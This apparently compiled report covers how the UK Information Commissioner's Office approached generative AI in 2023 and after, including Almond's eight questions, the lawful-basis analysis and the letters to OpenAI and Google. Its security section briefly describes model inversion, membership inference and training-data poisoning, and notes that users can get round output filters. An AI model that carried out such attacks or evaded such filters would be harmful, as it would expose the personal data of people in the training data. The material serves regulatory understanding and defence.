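# The UK Information Commissioner's Office and Generative AI in 2023

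## What did John Edwards inherit from Elizabeth Denham, and what did he change?

John Edwards succeeded Elizabeth Denham as head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in January 2022 and led it throughout 2023. Much of what the ICO told AI companies that year came from work done during Denham's tenure. The ICO was the United Kingdom's data protection regulator until September 2026 and enforced the rules on how organisations use information about people. In 2023 it had to work out what those rules meant for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other material on request. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in about two months. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The ICO responded in 2023 by publishing a blog post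 of eight questions for developers and users, writing to OpenAI, Google and other developers, and investigating My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app Snapchat.

### The regulator and its powers

Few organisations in Britain fell outside the ICO's remit, since hospitals, shops with customer lists and search engines all use information about people. The ICO also enforced freedom of information law and the rules on marketing calls and emails. Its remit covered ten Acts and regulations in all, according to its *New UK Information Commissioner begins term* (2022). The Commissioner was a corporation sole, meaning that one person held all the office's statutory powers (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). A new Commissioner could therefore change how the office behaved without first persuading a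 board.

The main rules are in the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the UK kept from EU law after Brexit. They apply to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data is a controller and has most of the duties. One that uses the data on a controller's behalf, such as a payroll company, is a processor. Any use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR. Consent is one such basis, but Pounder (2026) expects private organisations training AI systems to rely on "legitimate interests" (*GDPR in the age of AI*). To do so, an organisation must have a real purpose, need to use the data for that purpose, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. Before starting any use that is likely to put people at high risk, the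 controller must also write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which describes the risks and how the controller will reduce them.

Data protection law does not use the term "AI", as the ICO's *About this guidance* points out, so its duties depend on whether a system uses personal data, not on how anyone defines AI. LLM developers gathered much of their training text by web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Those pages often contain information about people, such as names in news stories, forum posts, staff directories and complaints about a neighbour. The law protects those people even when anyone can read the page. Copying the text, storing it and training a model on it are therefore all uses of personal data, and the company that chose to do them is a controller.

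When the ICO has doubts about a company, it can begin with a letter, which has no legal force. To compel an answer, it can serve an information notice under section 142 of the Data Protection Act. If the Commissioner concludes that an organisation has broken the law, the ICO can issue a reprimand, which is a formal finding of fault without a fine, or an enforcement notice, which orders the organisation to do something or to stop. Before an enforcement notice, the ICO may send a preliminary one setting out the alleged breaches and the proposed order, and the organisation can reply before any final decision. The ICO can also impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commissioner need not take these steps in order, and organisations can appeal to a tribunal against notices and fines.

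In *Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforcement measures*, the law firm Michelmores counted 152 enforcement actions by the ICO from January 2020 until some time after November 2022: 61 fines, 45 reprimands, 43 enforcement notices and three prosecutions. Marketing had the most cases of any sector, so nuisance calls and messages probably explain a good part of the total.

### Denham's work on AI

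Denham's office was working on AI well before ChatGPT. In March 2017 it reissued a 2014 paper on big data. Pedder (2017) wrote in *AI, machine learning and personal data* that it did so because profiling had spread and AI had arrived in virtual assistants and smart cars. In November 2018 the ICO appointed its first research fellow in AI, the computer scientist Reuben Binns. In March 2019 Simon McDougall, the executive in charge of technology policy, announced that Binns would lead a team to build an auditing framework for AI. McDougall (2019) wrote in *A call for participation* that AI was by then one of the ICO's top three priorities.

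The framework was meant to give the ICO's investigators a method for checking AI systems, and to show organisations what the investigators would look for. *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Binns and Gallo, 2019) divided it into a governance component, covering the measures any organisation must have in place to comply, and a component on risks specific to AI. From this work, the ICO's investigators got audit tools and procedures, which can extend to recovering and analysing the AI system itself. Organisations got detailed guidance in July 2020, a little later than the spring date McDougall had promised. They then got a risk toolkit, which Inside Privacy, in *UK ICO Updates Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, dates to 2022, after Denham had left.

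In October 2017, an independent review of the AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The government took up the idea in 2018, and the two bodies published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020, with separate parts for compliance teams, engineers and senior managers. A year later, the ICO asked 56 organisations what they thought of the guidance. *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance* (Hackston, 2021) reported that they found it useful but long, and that some thought parts of it suited large organisations better than small ones.

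Neither document is a statutory code. The 2020 guidance on AI and data protection uses "must" for what the law requires and "should" for good practice, which an organisation can ignore without penalty if it complies with the law some other way. The most important idea for 2023 is in Denham's foreword, which the privacy blogger Dissent (2020) reproduced in full in *UK ICO*. She wrote that the data protection questions for even the most complex AI project are "much the same ...": is the data used fairly, lawfully and transparently, do people understand how it is used, and is it secure? She allowed that some of the law needed more thought. Data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs, can seem hard to apply to a system that works out for itself what is relevant in a huge data set, but Denham thought existing techniques could reconcile the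 two.

That confidence was easier to hold in 2020. The guidance and its companion mostly covered systems that classify people or make predictions about them, such as a model that assesses credit risk. Those systems usually involve a known applicant and a decision to explain. Someone whose old forum posts ended up in a chatbot's training text may never have used the chatbot, and nobody has made a decision about them. The principles still apply, but much of the practical advice is less useful in that situation.

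### The handover and ICO25

Denham's term ended on 30 November 2021 and Edwards's began on 3 January 2022. In between, deputy commissioners took the regulatory decisions and Paul Arnold, the deputy chief executive, was responsible for the finances, according to the government's announcement, *John Edwards is confirmed as the new Information Commissioner* (2021). Edwards, a lawyer, had been New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner from February 2014 to December 2021. His British appointment was for five years.

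Edwards set out his priorities in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, in a three-year plan called ICO25. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner sets out focus on empowering people through information* (2022) names four areas of work: children's privacy, discrimination by AI systems, algorithms in the benefits system, and predatory marketing calls. Computer Weekly reported that the plan also covered the effect of AI in recruitment on certain groups. The plan therefore gave AI a prominent place, but as a threat to job applicants and benefit claimants, which was also how Denham's office had mostly approached it.

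Edwards liked to mention one result of the ICO's work on benefits. The ICO looked at how local authorities and the Department for Work and Pensions used algorithms and found no evidence of harm or financial loss to claimants. That is somewhat reassuring, though the finding that people were significantly involved before any final decision appears to rest on what the councils told the ICO.

### Enforcement changed

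Edwards's clearest change was to how the ICO enforced the law. He inherited an office with a mixed reputation. Critics had called its enforcement inconsistent and opaque since 2018, according to Slaughter and May's (2023) review of his first year. At the launch of ICO25, he promised business certainty about the law and "a predictable approach to enforcement action" (Clifford Chance, *ICO25*, 2022). He gave the details on 22 November 2022 in a speech to data protection officers, *How the ICO enforces* (2022). Lawyers picked up his phrase "regulating for outcomes, not outputs". In practice, according to Mishcon de Reya's (2022) summary of the speech, the ICO would use all its measures, including warnings, reprimands, orders and fines, and would publicise them.

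The change affected public bodies most. Edwards argued that fining a public body only creates a "money-go-round", and Trendall (2022), in *ICO 'not going easy on government', data watchdog chief says*, expected fewer and smaller fines for them and more public reprimands. Two weeks after the speech, the ICO began to publish all its reprimands, going back to January 2022, unless it had a good reason not to, such as national security. Eckersley (2022) explained in *Providing certainty on how we enforce the laws we regulate* that the ICO had previously published fines, enforcement notices and audit summaries routinely, but not reprimands.

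The policy has serious critics. Open Rights Group, in *Reset the ICO*, a campaign for a stronger regulator, complains of "weak reprimands instead of fines" and counts regulatory action in one of 25,582 complaints made in 2024. The figure is striking, although it comes from a campaign and the ICO can open investigations without a complaint. But the softer line on fines was for public bodies, and OpenAI, Google and Snap are private companies. With them, the ICO still preferred early, visible steps short of a fine. Edwards later described the Snap investigation as a signal that would make the rest of the industry think about its own compliance.

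### AI policy mostly did not

On AI, Edwards kept Denham's guidance and extended it. The ICO published an updated version on 15 March 2023, after British companies had asked for clearer requirements on fairness. The changes, which the ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* lists chapter by chapter, were these:

- The ICO rearranged the text around the data protection principles, so that later additions would be easier to make.
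- A new chapter on fairness separated fairness in data protection law from algorithmic fairness, bias and discrimination, and described technical ways to reduce bias.
- A new annex followed fairness through the life of a system, from the framing of the problem to its retirement.
- Transparency got a short chapter of its own.
- The chapter on lawfulness gained material on inferences about people and on special category data, the kinds with extra legal protection, such as data on health or ethnicity.
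- The advice on DPIAs grew. An organisation should now show that it had considered "less risky alternatives", as Hunton Privacy Blog's *UK ICO Issues Updated Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) noted.

Neither the list nor the thirty or so new glossary terms include generative AI or language models, though ChatGPT had been public for three and a half months. This is most likely because the update kept a promise from ICO25, and the ICO had probably drafted most of it before ChatGPT took off. Still, a developer who turned to the ICO's main AI guidance that March would have found a lot about biased hiring tools and very little about scraping the web. Stephen Almond, a senior ICO official, published the eight questions in a blog post nineteen days after the update.

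### What Edwards said about generative AI

Edwards's own remarks on the subject came mostly in late 2023. In October he told the ICO's annual conference for data protection practitioners that a year earlier nobody would have heard of "a little thing called ChatGPT". He said organisations needed certainty about where they stood on AI and the public needed reassurance. According to UKAuthority, he pointed to guidance on biometrics, a report on emerging technologies, and the 2020 guidance with the Alan Turing Institute as help, but none of these was about chatbots.

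He was more combative with the news service MLex, which interviewed him at a meeting of privacy regulators in Bermuda. He argued that regulators needed to meet the privacy risks of generative AI more assertively than they had met the business models of social media more than a decade earlier. Swift (2023) reported in *In cases like Snap AI chatbot, Edwards seeks 'agile enforcement'* that he now thought the ICO was ready for an "agile" spectrum of responses. He was friendlier toward companies that wanted to comply, saying "we're there to walk with you". Edwards repeated the comparison with social media the next May in a speech called *No regulatory wild west* (2024). He recalled a commitment that the ICO would not "miss the boat" on AI as policymakers and regulators had with social media, but did not say how anyone could tell whether it had kept that commitment.

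Edwards made the fullest statement on 6 December 2023 at a summit of techUK, the technology industry's trade body, where he warned that "2024 cannot be the year that consumers lose trust in AI" (Edwards, 2023). He cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. The respondents were Americans, as he acknowledged, so the survey provides little direct evidence about Britain. He argued on economic grounds that people who do not trust AI will use it less, which reduces the benefit for everyone.

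Edwards also warned that companies which persistently misused customers' data for commercial advantage would be punished, and that the ICO would, where appropriate, seek fines to match their gains. That day's press release was milder, saying that his office would view such misuse "negatively". He reminded the audience that the ICO could order a company to stop using data and delete it, and cited its action against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company it had fined £7.5 million in 2022. But as he had told them a few minutes earlier, a tribunal had ruled that Clearview fell outside the reach of UK data protection law, and the ICO was still seeking permission to appeal.

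Edwards did not depart from Almond's position on the law. JD Supra's *Your 2023 Wrapped* (2023) summarises Almond's questions as covering lawful basis, controller status, DPIAs, transparency, security, unnecessary use of data, individual rights and automated decisions, all of which were existing duties. Edwards told techUK that "the same data rules apply here as they always have done". He also cited with approval Almond's evidence to a House of Lords committee, including the point that the ICO could act against both the developers of a model and the organisations that deploy it. Both men were restating Denham's foreword of 2020. Edwards added an argument for complying, based on public trust, and a threat to take the profit out of breaking the law.

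I think the shared position is right about which law applies, but it leaves the harder matter open.

A developer who accepts that it needs a lawful basis still has to know whether scraping much of the web can satisfy one. Edwards had said in October that organisations lacked certainty, and in May 2024 the ICO was still consulting on its "initial thoughts" about generative AI. The ICO's *Debunking data protection myths about AI* (2025) repeats that organisations must follow the same rules whatever the technology, but concedes that the ICO must move quickly to provide certainty "in exactly how the law applies".

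### After Edwards

Edwards resigned on 19 June 2026 after an investigation into complaints about his conduct at work, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions under an Act Parliament passed in 2025. The regulator's powers are the same, but a board now shares the decisions one person used to make. Paul Arnold, who was responsible for the accounts between Denham and Edwards, runs the Commission as interim chief executive alongside seven non-executive members. The government was still recruiting a chair at the end of September, and on 26 November the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) described the same leadership in *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*.

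## What did the eight questions ask of developers and users?

The eight questions asked developers and users of generative AI whether they were meeting their existing duties under the UK GDPR. Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, published them on 3 April 2023 in the ICO blog post *Generative AI* (2023). The week before, almost two thousand academics and technology experts had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. Almond took no side on the moratorium, but he wanted readers to look at how the technology used personal data. He argued that although the technology was new, "the principles of data protection law remain the same" and applied even to data from publicly accessible sources.

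The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Data protection* (2023), called the post "guidance" and linked it to Italy's action against ChatGPT, which Almond had not mentioned. It was a blog post, so courts did not have to take it into account as they must a relevant statutory code. But the duties behind the questions were binding, and Almond wrote that the ICO would put the questions to organisations and act against those breaking the law.

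Almond asked the questions without answering most of them. In November 2023 the ICO was still "refining policy positions", according to slides for a practitioners' forum. It then consulted in five parts between January and August 2024, and received replies from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. It published its response on 10 December (ICO, 2024). In October 2026 its successor, the Information Commission, published new expectations for developers. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists transparency, lawful basis and individual rights among the topics, and Almond's post had included all three.

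An invented example shows what the questions require of developers and users. A running club's public web page gives a member's full name and past jobs, and mentions that she returned to the club after cancer treatment. A developer copies the page into the training set for an LLM. Later, a recruitment agency pays to use the model to sort job applications, and the member applies for a job through the agency.

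### Lawful basis

When Almond wrote, Article 6 of the UK GDPR listed six lawful bases. He mentioned consent and legitimate interests as examples, but did not say which would suit an LLM. In January 2024 the ICO's *Generative AI first call for evidence* found five of the six unlikely to be available for training on scraped data, and the December response explained why:

- **Consent:** the developer has no relationship with the runner, who could not have expected this use of her data. She could hardly withdraw consent if that meant retraining the model.
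- **Contract:** she has no contract with the developer.
- **Legal obligation:** no law requires the developer to scrape the web.
- **Vital interests:** training a model does not protect anyone's life.
- **Public task:** a commercial developer has no official role to perform. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, wanted this basis kept open for public-sector AI, but the ICO thought it highly unlikely that public bodies could use it either.

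The remaining lawful basis is legitimate interests, which has a three-part test of purpose, necessity and balance. The purpose must be specific. Selling a model can count as a purpose, but a developer that claims a benefit to society must provide evidence of it.

The ICO changed its position on necessity. In January it understood that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides. Publishers and others in the creative industries replied that developers could license data instead. By December the ICO no longer considered the matter settled, and it expected developers to explain why they could not use another source. The developer in the example therefore has to explain why it needed pages like the running club's, and it can't justify scraping them by saying that other developers scrape too.

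The balancing test is even harder. The ICO calls scraping "invisible processing" because people do not know it is happening. They therefore cannot object to it. The ICO concluded that developers who were not open about their data would struggle to pass the test.

Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, objected that training on scraped data could not meet the legitimate interests test at all. Other civil society groups told the ICO that people's rights would override developers' interests in most cases, because people lose control of their data and cannot understand the consequences. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, disagreed, accepting in its *Call for evidence response* that a developer could in principle pass the test with suitable technical and organisational measures. Of the 31 respondents who used the ICO's survey form for this part,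 19 agreed with its initial analysis.

The ICO kept legitimate interests available because each developer might be able to prove its case. But ruling out the other five lawful bases doesn't show that any developer satisfies this one, and the ICO also reported that it had received too little verifiable evidence to judge whether the proposed safeguards worked. Privacy International seems to have had the stronger argument about the practices of 2024. The ICO's position makes more sense as an offer to developers who improve, but it leaves open the possibility that much of the training already done had no lawful basis.

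Details of the runner's cancer treatment are health data, which is special category data, so the developer also needs a condition under Article 9. One condition covers information that a person has "manifestly made public", but the club may have written the page without her. The developer can't argue that it never meant to collect health data, since the ICO says intention makes no difference. In December 2024 the ICO was still examining developers' use of such data.

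The recruitment agency did not scrape the page, so it first has to find a lawful basis for its own use of personal data, meaning the applications it feeds into the model and whatever the model produces about the applicants.

### Controller or processor

Articles 4, 26 and 28 define controllers, joint controllers and processors and divide the duties between them. Almond told developers that if they trained on personal data, they had a controller's obligations. Organisations using or adapting someone else's model might be any of the three.

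A contract cannot settle who is a controller and who is a processor, because that depends in law on who actually makes the decisions. This is hard to determine when customers can reach a model only through the developer's own systems. An agency might choose to use the model to sort job applications, but the developer has already chosen the training data, the model's design and its safeguards. The ICO therefore thinks the two will often be joint controllers when the agency uses the model. Developers mostly wanted to be processors at that stage, which would give them far fewer duties.

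The ICO kept its position. It also rejected the argument that, because customers benefit too, a developer remains a processor when it uses their data to improve its own model. If the developer keeps the runner's application for further training, it is a controller for that use. But joint control does not make the agency and the developer each responsible for everything, and they can agree who does what.

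### Data protection impact assessment

Article 35 sets out the duty to write a DPIA and requires the controller to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Scraping for generative AI meets two of the ICO's criteria for high risk because it uses innovative technology and involves invisible processing.

A developer has to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it knows what customers will do with the model. The ICO recognised this difficulty but did not accept it as an excuse. It asked how a developer that does not know a model's future uses can ensure that those uses respect people's rights. A simpler problem in April 2023 was that several large models were already on the market, and a developer that had trained one without a DPIA could no longer write the assessment in time.

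The agency needs to consider its own risks, such as the model marking the runner down for gaps in her employment. In June 2023 Almond said businesses had to address the risks "in their context", even when they used the same technology. The Independent's *Protect personal data when introducing AI, privacy watchdog warns businesses* quotes him comparing a chatbot for cinema customers with one for a sexual health clinic. The ICO later examined this duty closely in its investigation of Snap.

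### Transparency

Under Article 14, an organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source must tell that person, normally within a month. The notice must cover who holds the data, why, on what lawful basis, and where it came from. The organisation is exempt if contacting people would take disproportionate effort, but it must then make the information public.

A developer with billions of pages will rely on that exemption. It may have the runner's name but no address for her, and finding one would mean collecting more data about her. So it publishes a notice, and the dispute is then about how much the notice should reveal. Some developers told the ICO that a broad category such as "publicly accessible information" was enough. The runner could read that and still not know whether the club's page was in the training set.

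The ICO found that many developers using scraped data were not meeting even their basic duties under Article 14. It wanted accessible, specific information that would let people understand what personal data the developer had collected, and it expected developers to test whether their measures worked. It did not require a searchable list of sources, although one civil society group had proposed a public AI registry.

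The agency has a more ordinary task because it collects the application from the runner herself. Article 13 therefore applies, and the agency must give her the information when it collects the application, including who will receive her data.

### Security

Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 require security appropriate to the risk. Besides ordinary leaks, Almond named three kinds of attack on AI systems. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* explains the first two with examples that predate ChatGPT.

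In a **model inversion** attack, someone who already knows a little about a person in the training data uses the model's outputs to infer more. Researchers showed that an attacker with some demographic details about patients could infer their genetic markers from a medical model that predicted anticoagulant doses. In another case, researchers sent many generated faces to a facial recognition system and used its confidence scores to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. Human reviewers could match the reconstructions to the right people with 95 per cent accuracy.

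**Membership inference** shows only whether a person was in the training data. A model is often unusually confident about examples it was trained on, and an attacker can look for that confidence. The harm depends on the data set. Learning that the runner appears in a copy of the public web reveals very little about her. But if the developer had further trained the model on a cancer charity's patient forum, her presence in that data alone would suggest a diagnosis.

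**Data poisoning** means corrupting the training data. Lewis Silkin's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports the ICO's 2026 warning that attackers may do this to cause harm or extract sensitive data. Scraped training sets are vulnerable because anyone can publish a web page. Someone with a grudge against the runner could publish dozens of false pages about her, which a developer might then scrape.

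An LLM may also reproduce a passage from its training data when a user types the right opening words. Developers can limit how many queries a customer makes and watch for suspicious patterns, but these measures are much less practical once they have released a copy of the model. The agency should ask its supplier about these risks and protect the applications it sends.

### Unnecessary processing

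This question restates the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c), which Denham had thought existing techniques could reconcile with AI. The ICO's guidance forbids collecting personal data on the off-chance that it will be useful later. Developers come uncomfortably close to doing this when they assemble training data for a general-purpose LLM.

Developers answer that large and varied data sets make models work better and help them avoid bias. That may justify using a lot of text, but not every name in it. A model can learn how people write about running clubs from a page where the runner's name has been replaced. Developers can also exclude whole categories of site or train partly on artificial data, though the ICO considers it an open question how far artificial data can replace real data. None of these measures removes every identifying detail, since the runner's job history might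 identify her without her name.

The agency has an easier job because it can remove names, addresses, health information and anything irrelevant to the vacancy before it sends applications to the model.

### Individual rights

Articles 15 to 21 of the UK GDPR include people's rights to see their data, correct it, erase it and object to its use. Organisations normally have a month to respond to a request. For example, a runner could ask a developer to erase the data it took about them from their club's page.

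The developer must first find the page. It may say that it cannot tell which data is hers, and Article 11 relaxes some duties where an organisation cannot identify someone. But the developer must show that this is true and let her supply more information, such as the page's address. It can then delete the page from the stored training set, though the model has already learned from it. Retraining is slow and expensive, and the ICO's view was that techniques for making a model "unlearn" particular data did not work at the scale of large models.

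Developers preferred output filters, which stop a model from displaying certain information. The ICO replied that filters may not be enough because the data stays in the model, and civil society groups added that users can often get round the filters. If a model contains personal data, the ICO expects the developer to be able to handle requests about the model as well as the training set. Some developers denied that their models store personal data, and the ICO conceded that this needed more research.

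A developer relying on legitimate interests can refuse the runner's erasure request if it has an overriding reason to continue using her data, but it must consider her case individually. Some developers also cited court rulings on search engines, which collect web pages in much the same way. The ICO was not persuaded, partly because a search engine can remove a result on request and an LLM developer usually cannot do anything comparable.

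Almond's post said that organisations must be able to respond. Twenty months later, the ICO was "increasingly concerned" that many could not, and said their processing might therefore be unlawful.

The agency can erase the runner's application and its own records of the model's output, but it cannot alter another company's model. If the two companies are joint controllers, they must decide which of them will handle her request.

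### Solely automated decisions

The eighth question was mainly for users. In 2023 Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions applied to decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. If the agency let the model reject the runner without human involvement, it would need one of these exceptions. An LLM makes it harder to tell whether a decision is solely automated, because a recruiter may read the model's fluent summary and approve its recommendation without opening the application.

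Parliament has since changed this rule. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

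The agency may now rely on legitimate interests for many such decisions, according to the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The agency must tell the runner about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for special category data, and would apply if the model used information about her cancer treatment. Public Law Project, a legal charity, opposed the change while it was before Parliament because it removed the old right for decisions that don't use such data. In practice, a person might not look at the runner's application until after the model has turned her down.

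### What the list left out

Almond did not ask whether a model's output about people is accurate. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and the ICO's AI guidance already had a chapter on accuracy. His question about individual rights mentioned rectification, but a person has to discover an error before asking for it to be corrected. An LLM might combine the runner's name with someone else's history and report that an employer dismissed her for theft, even if everything on the club's page is accurate.

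The ICO took up accuracy in April 2024. It decided that the standard depends on the tool's purpose. A tool that people consult for facts needs to be much more reliable than one for writing fiction, which can invent things. The ICO said developers should know how accurate their training data is and tell customers how far to trust the outputs. One large developer replied that it could not verify all the personal data in its training set. The ICO accepted that there were limits, but maintained that better data would reduce errors even if it could not prevent them. A law firm reasonably objected that developers might put less work into accuracy if a disclaimer were enough to comply. The ICO promised to consider examples of good practice for later guidance.

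The questions also didn't mention children, although children's privacy was one of Edwards's priorities in ICO25. A child may not understand a privacy notice, and may tell a chatbot things that an adult would keep private. The general duties covered children's data, but none of the questions prompted developers to consider whether children would use their products.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that includes guidance on children's data (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). On 29 May the ICO (2026) listed the code among its work for the year ahead.

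## How did the ICO deal with OpenAI, Google and other developers?

The ICO mostly dealt with AI developers by asking for documents and talking to them in private. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began by ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante said OpenAI had no lawful basis for collecting the personal data it trained on and had not informed the people concerned. It also said that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The ICO published the eight questions four days after the Italian order, but did not ask OpenAI for documents until 15 June.

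The Italian approach was fast and forced OpenAI to respond, and within a month people had a notice and a form they could use. But the Garante acted before hearing OpenAI's side, Italians lost the service for four weeks, and OpenAI did not have to retrain the models it had already built on scraped data.

The ICO could argue that reading a company's documents first lets a regulator target the actual fault and defend its order on appeal. It also had reason to hesitate before stopping a popular product over a legal question it had not yet answered. But the company carries on while the regulator investigates. The Italian approach looks better for privacy notices and age checks, which don't need long study. Neither regulator settled the harder question of scraped training data that spring.

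### The letters of 15 June 2023

OpenAI replied to Almond's blog post on 14 April. The ICO has not released that reply, but its next letter to OpenAI, sent on 15 June, reveals a little of it. The letter refers to DPIAs that OpenAI had mentioned for its GPT models, and to OpenAI's statement that it processed some personal data on the basis of legitimate interests (ICO, 2023). Earlier in the week of OpenAI's reply, the Garante had told the company to stop relying on its contract with users and to choose between consent and legitimate interests.

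In a letter to OpenAI, Almond made ten requests and set a deadline of 6 July, three weeks away. The ICO (2023) sent Google a similar letter the same day, with the same deadline, about its chatbot Bard and the underlying LLM, PaLM 2.

| Request to OpenAI | Closest of the eight questions | Request to Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1. DPIAs for the GPT models | DPIA | Same, for Bard and PaLM 2 |
| 2. Written assessments of legitimate interests, or an account of how OpenAI did the three-part test | Lawful basis | Same |
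| 3. A complete list of open-source training datasets, and any assessment of how much personal data they contain | Unnecessary processing, loosely | Names and brief descriptions of all publicly accessible sources |
| 4. A complete list of third parties and other sources of personal data | None | Same, plus personal data from other Google and Alphabet services |
| 5. Tests of whether someone could get personal data out of the models | Security | Not in the released text |
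| 6. Filters that remove personal data from outputs | Unnecessary processing, loosely | Same |
| 7. Steps to keep personal data in the training set accurate, and to correct or erase errors | Individual rights, in part | Same |
| 8. Protection against model inversion, membership inference and leaks in outputs | Security | Not in the released text |
| 9. The number and main themes of data protection requests and complaints from people in the UK since 1 January 2023 | Individual rights | Same, for services using PaLM 2 |
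| 10. Any assessment of whether under-18s were likely to use the services, and of compliance with the Children's code | None | Same |

The Children's code is the ICO's statutory code for online services that children are likely to use. The questions about children and accuracy covered the two subjects missing from Almond's blog post. Both were in the Garante's order, so the ICO may have taken them from there, although children's privacy was already one of Edwards's priorities.

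Almond did not ask the companies whether they were controllers, what they told people about the use of their data, or whether anyone used their models for solely automated decisions. The first omission makes sense, since both companies had trained their own models and were plainly controllers for that training. Automated decisions are mostly a matter for the companies' customers. It is harder to see why he left out transparency. The ICO could read the companies' public notices, but it could not learn from them how OpenAI had decided that its notices were sufficient.

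The ICO's requests for complete lists of training sources were probably the most demanding for OpenAI. In its technical report on GPT-4 that March, the company had declined to describe how it built the training dataset, citing competition and safety.

The ICO's letter to Google has eight numbered requests, one of them blacked out. The main addition concerns data from Google's other services. Google runs an email service, a video site and a search engine, so it could in principle have trained PaLM 2 on material users had given it for other purposes. OpenAI had no comparable store of personal data.

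### The threatened information notice

Almond ended both letters by warning that if the company did not provide the information, the Commissioner might serve an information notice, and that failure to comply with one "is an offence". It was an offence under the Data Protection Act 1998, but it is not under the 2018 Act, which Almond cited. Under the 2018 Act, the Commissioner can impose a civil penalty on a company that ignores a notice, up to the ICO's highest maximum (section 155), and a court can order the company to comply (section 145). The Act does make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in reply to a notice (section 144), or to destroy or hide information to keep it from the Commissioner (section 148).

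The error probably had little practical effect. Almond listed the right consequences, a fine and a court order, and the maximum penalty would worry Google more than a conviction for failing to answer a letter. The released correspondence does not show that the ICO served a notice on either company.

On the day he signed the letters, Almond also gave a public warning at an event run by the news organisation Politico. According to the ICO's press release, *Don’t be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023), he promised to check whether businesses had "tackled privacy risks before introducing generative AI" and to act where poor use of data put people at risk of harm. The release does not mention OpenAI, Google or the letters. ChatGPT had been public for more than six months and Bard was already available in Britain, so the ICO could only check these two products after their release.

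In the same press release, the ICO offered help to companies unsure of the law, including an advice service and its "regulatory sandbox", where organisations develop products with the regulator's support.

### Meta, Microsoft, X and LinkedIn

According to its freedom of information response of 3 July 2024, the ICO saw no need to send Meta a similar initial request because the company had told it about its approach unprompted (ICO, 2024). By then, a year after the letters, the ICO was still discussing the lawful basis for training, the most basic of the eight questions, with OpenAI, Google and Meta.

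The ICO sent Microsoft a letter, which it released on 29 October 2024 in answer to a request that also covered X, LinkedIn and Spotify (ICO, 2024). It had not engaged with Spotify as part of this work. Officials met with X and LinkedIn before asking them for documents.

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, was sharing data with xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk also controlled. In its *X generative AI follow up request for information* (2024), dated 19 February, the ICO asked for the DPIA on sharing X data to develop a search system. It also asked how xAI had used X data to develop the first version of its chatbot, Grok. It requested the DPIA and legitimate interests assessment for fine-tuning the chatbot (training an existing model further for a narrower purpose), and any risk assessments X had done before adding Grok to its paid subscription. X had until 15 March to respond.

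The ICO asked for less from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In *ICO/LinkedIn follow up*, Steele (2024) asked on 18 June for the DPIAs on two generative AI features and the information shown to people using those features. She gave LinkedIn ten days to respond and invited it to contribute to the ICO's consultation on generative AI.

The ICO did not threaten an information notice in either released message. Officials thanked X for the "opportunity to continue working together", and Steele asked LinkedIn to say if the deadline caused any problem. Officials may simply write this way after a meeting has gone well. The 2023 letters to OpenAI and Google were still firmer than these later requests, although the ICO knew more about the technology by 2024.

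### What remains secret

The letters are public because someone made a freedom of information request in June 2024, but the companies' answers are not. The ICO withheld all its later correspondence with OpenAI, Google and Meta about the lawful basis for training, along with parts of the Google letter and of the messages to X and LinkedIn.

The main legal ground is section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which exempts information that another law forbids a public body to disclose. Here that law is section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it a crime for the Commissioner and staff to disclose non-public information they obtained through their work about an identifiable business, unless they have lawful authority. They have that authority if, for example, disclosure is necessary in the public interest, but the ICO decided that none of the exceptions applied.

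For X and LinkedIn, the ICO also used section 31, which protects regulators' investigations and other functions. This exemption requires a public interest test. The ICO accepted that the public had an interest in knowing about the discussions, but concluded that companies would be less candid if they expected their answers to be published. It withheld the names and contact details of staff under section 40.

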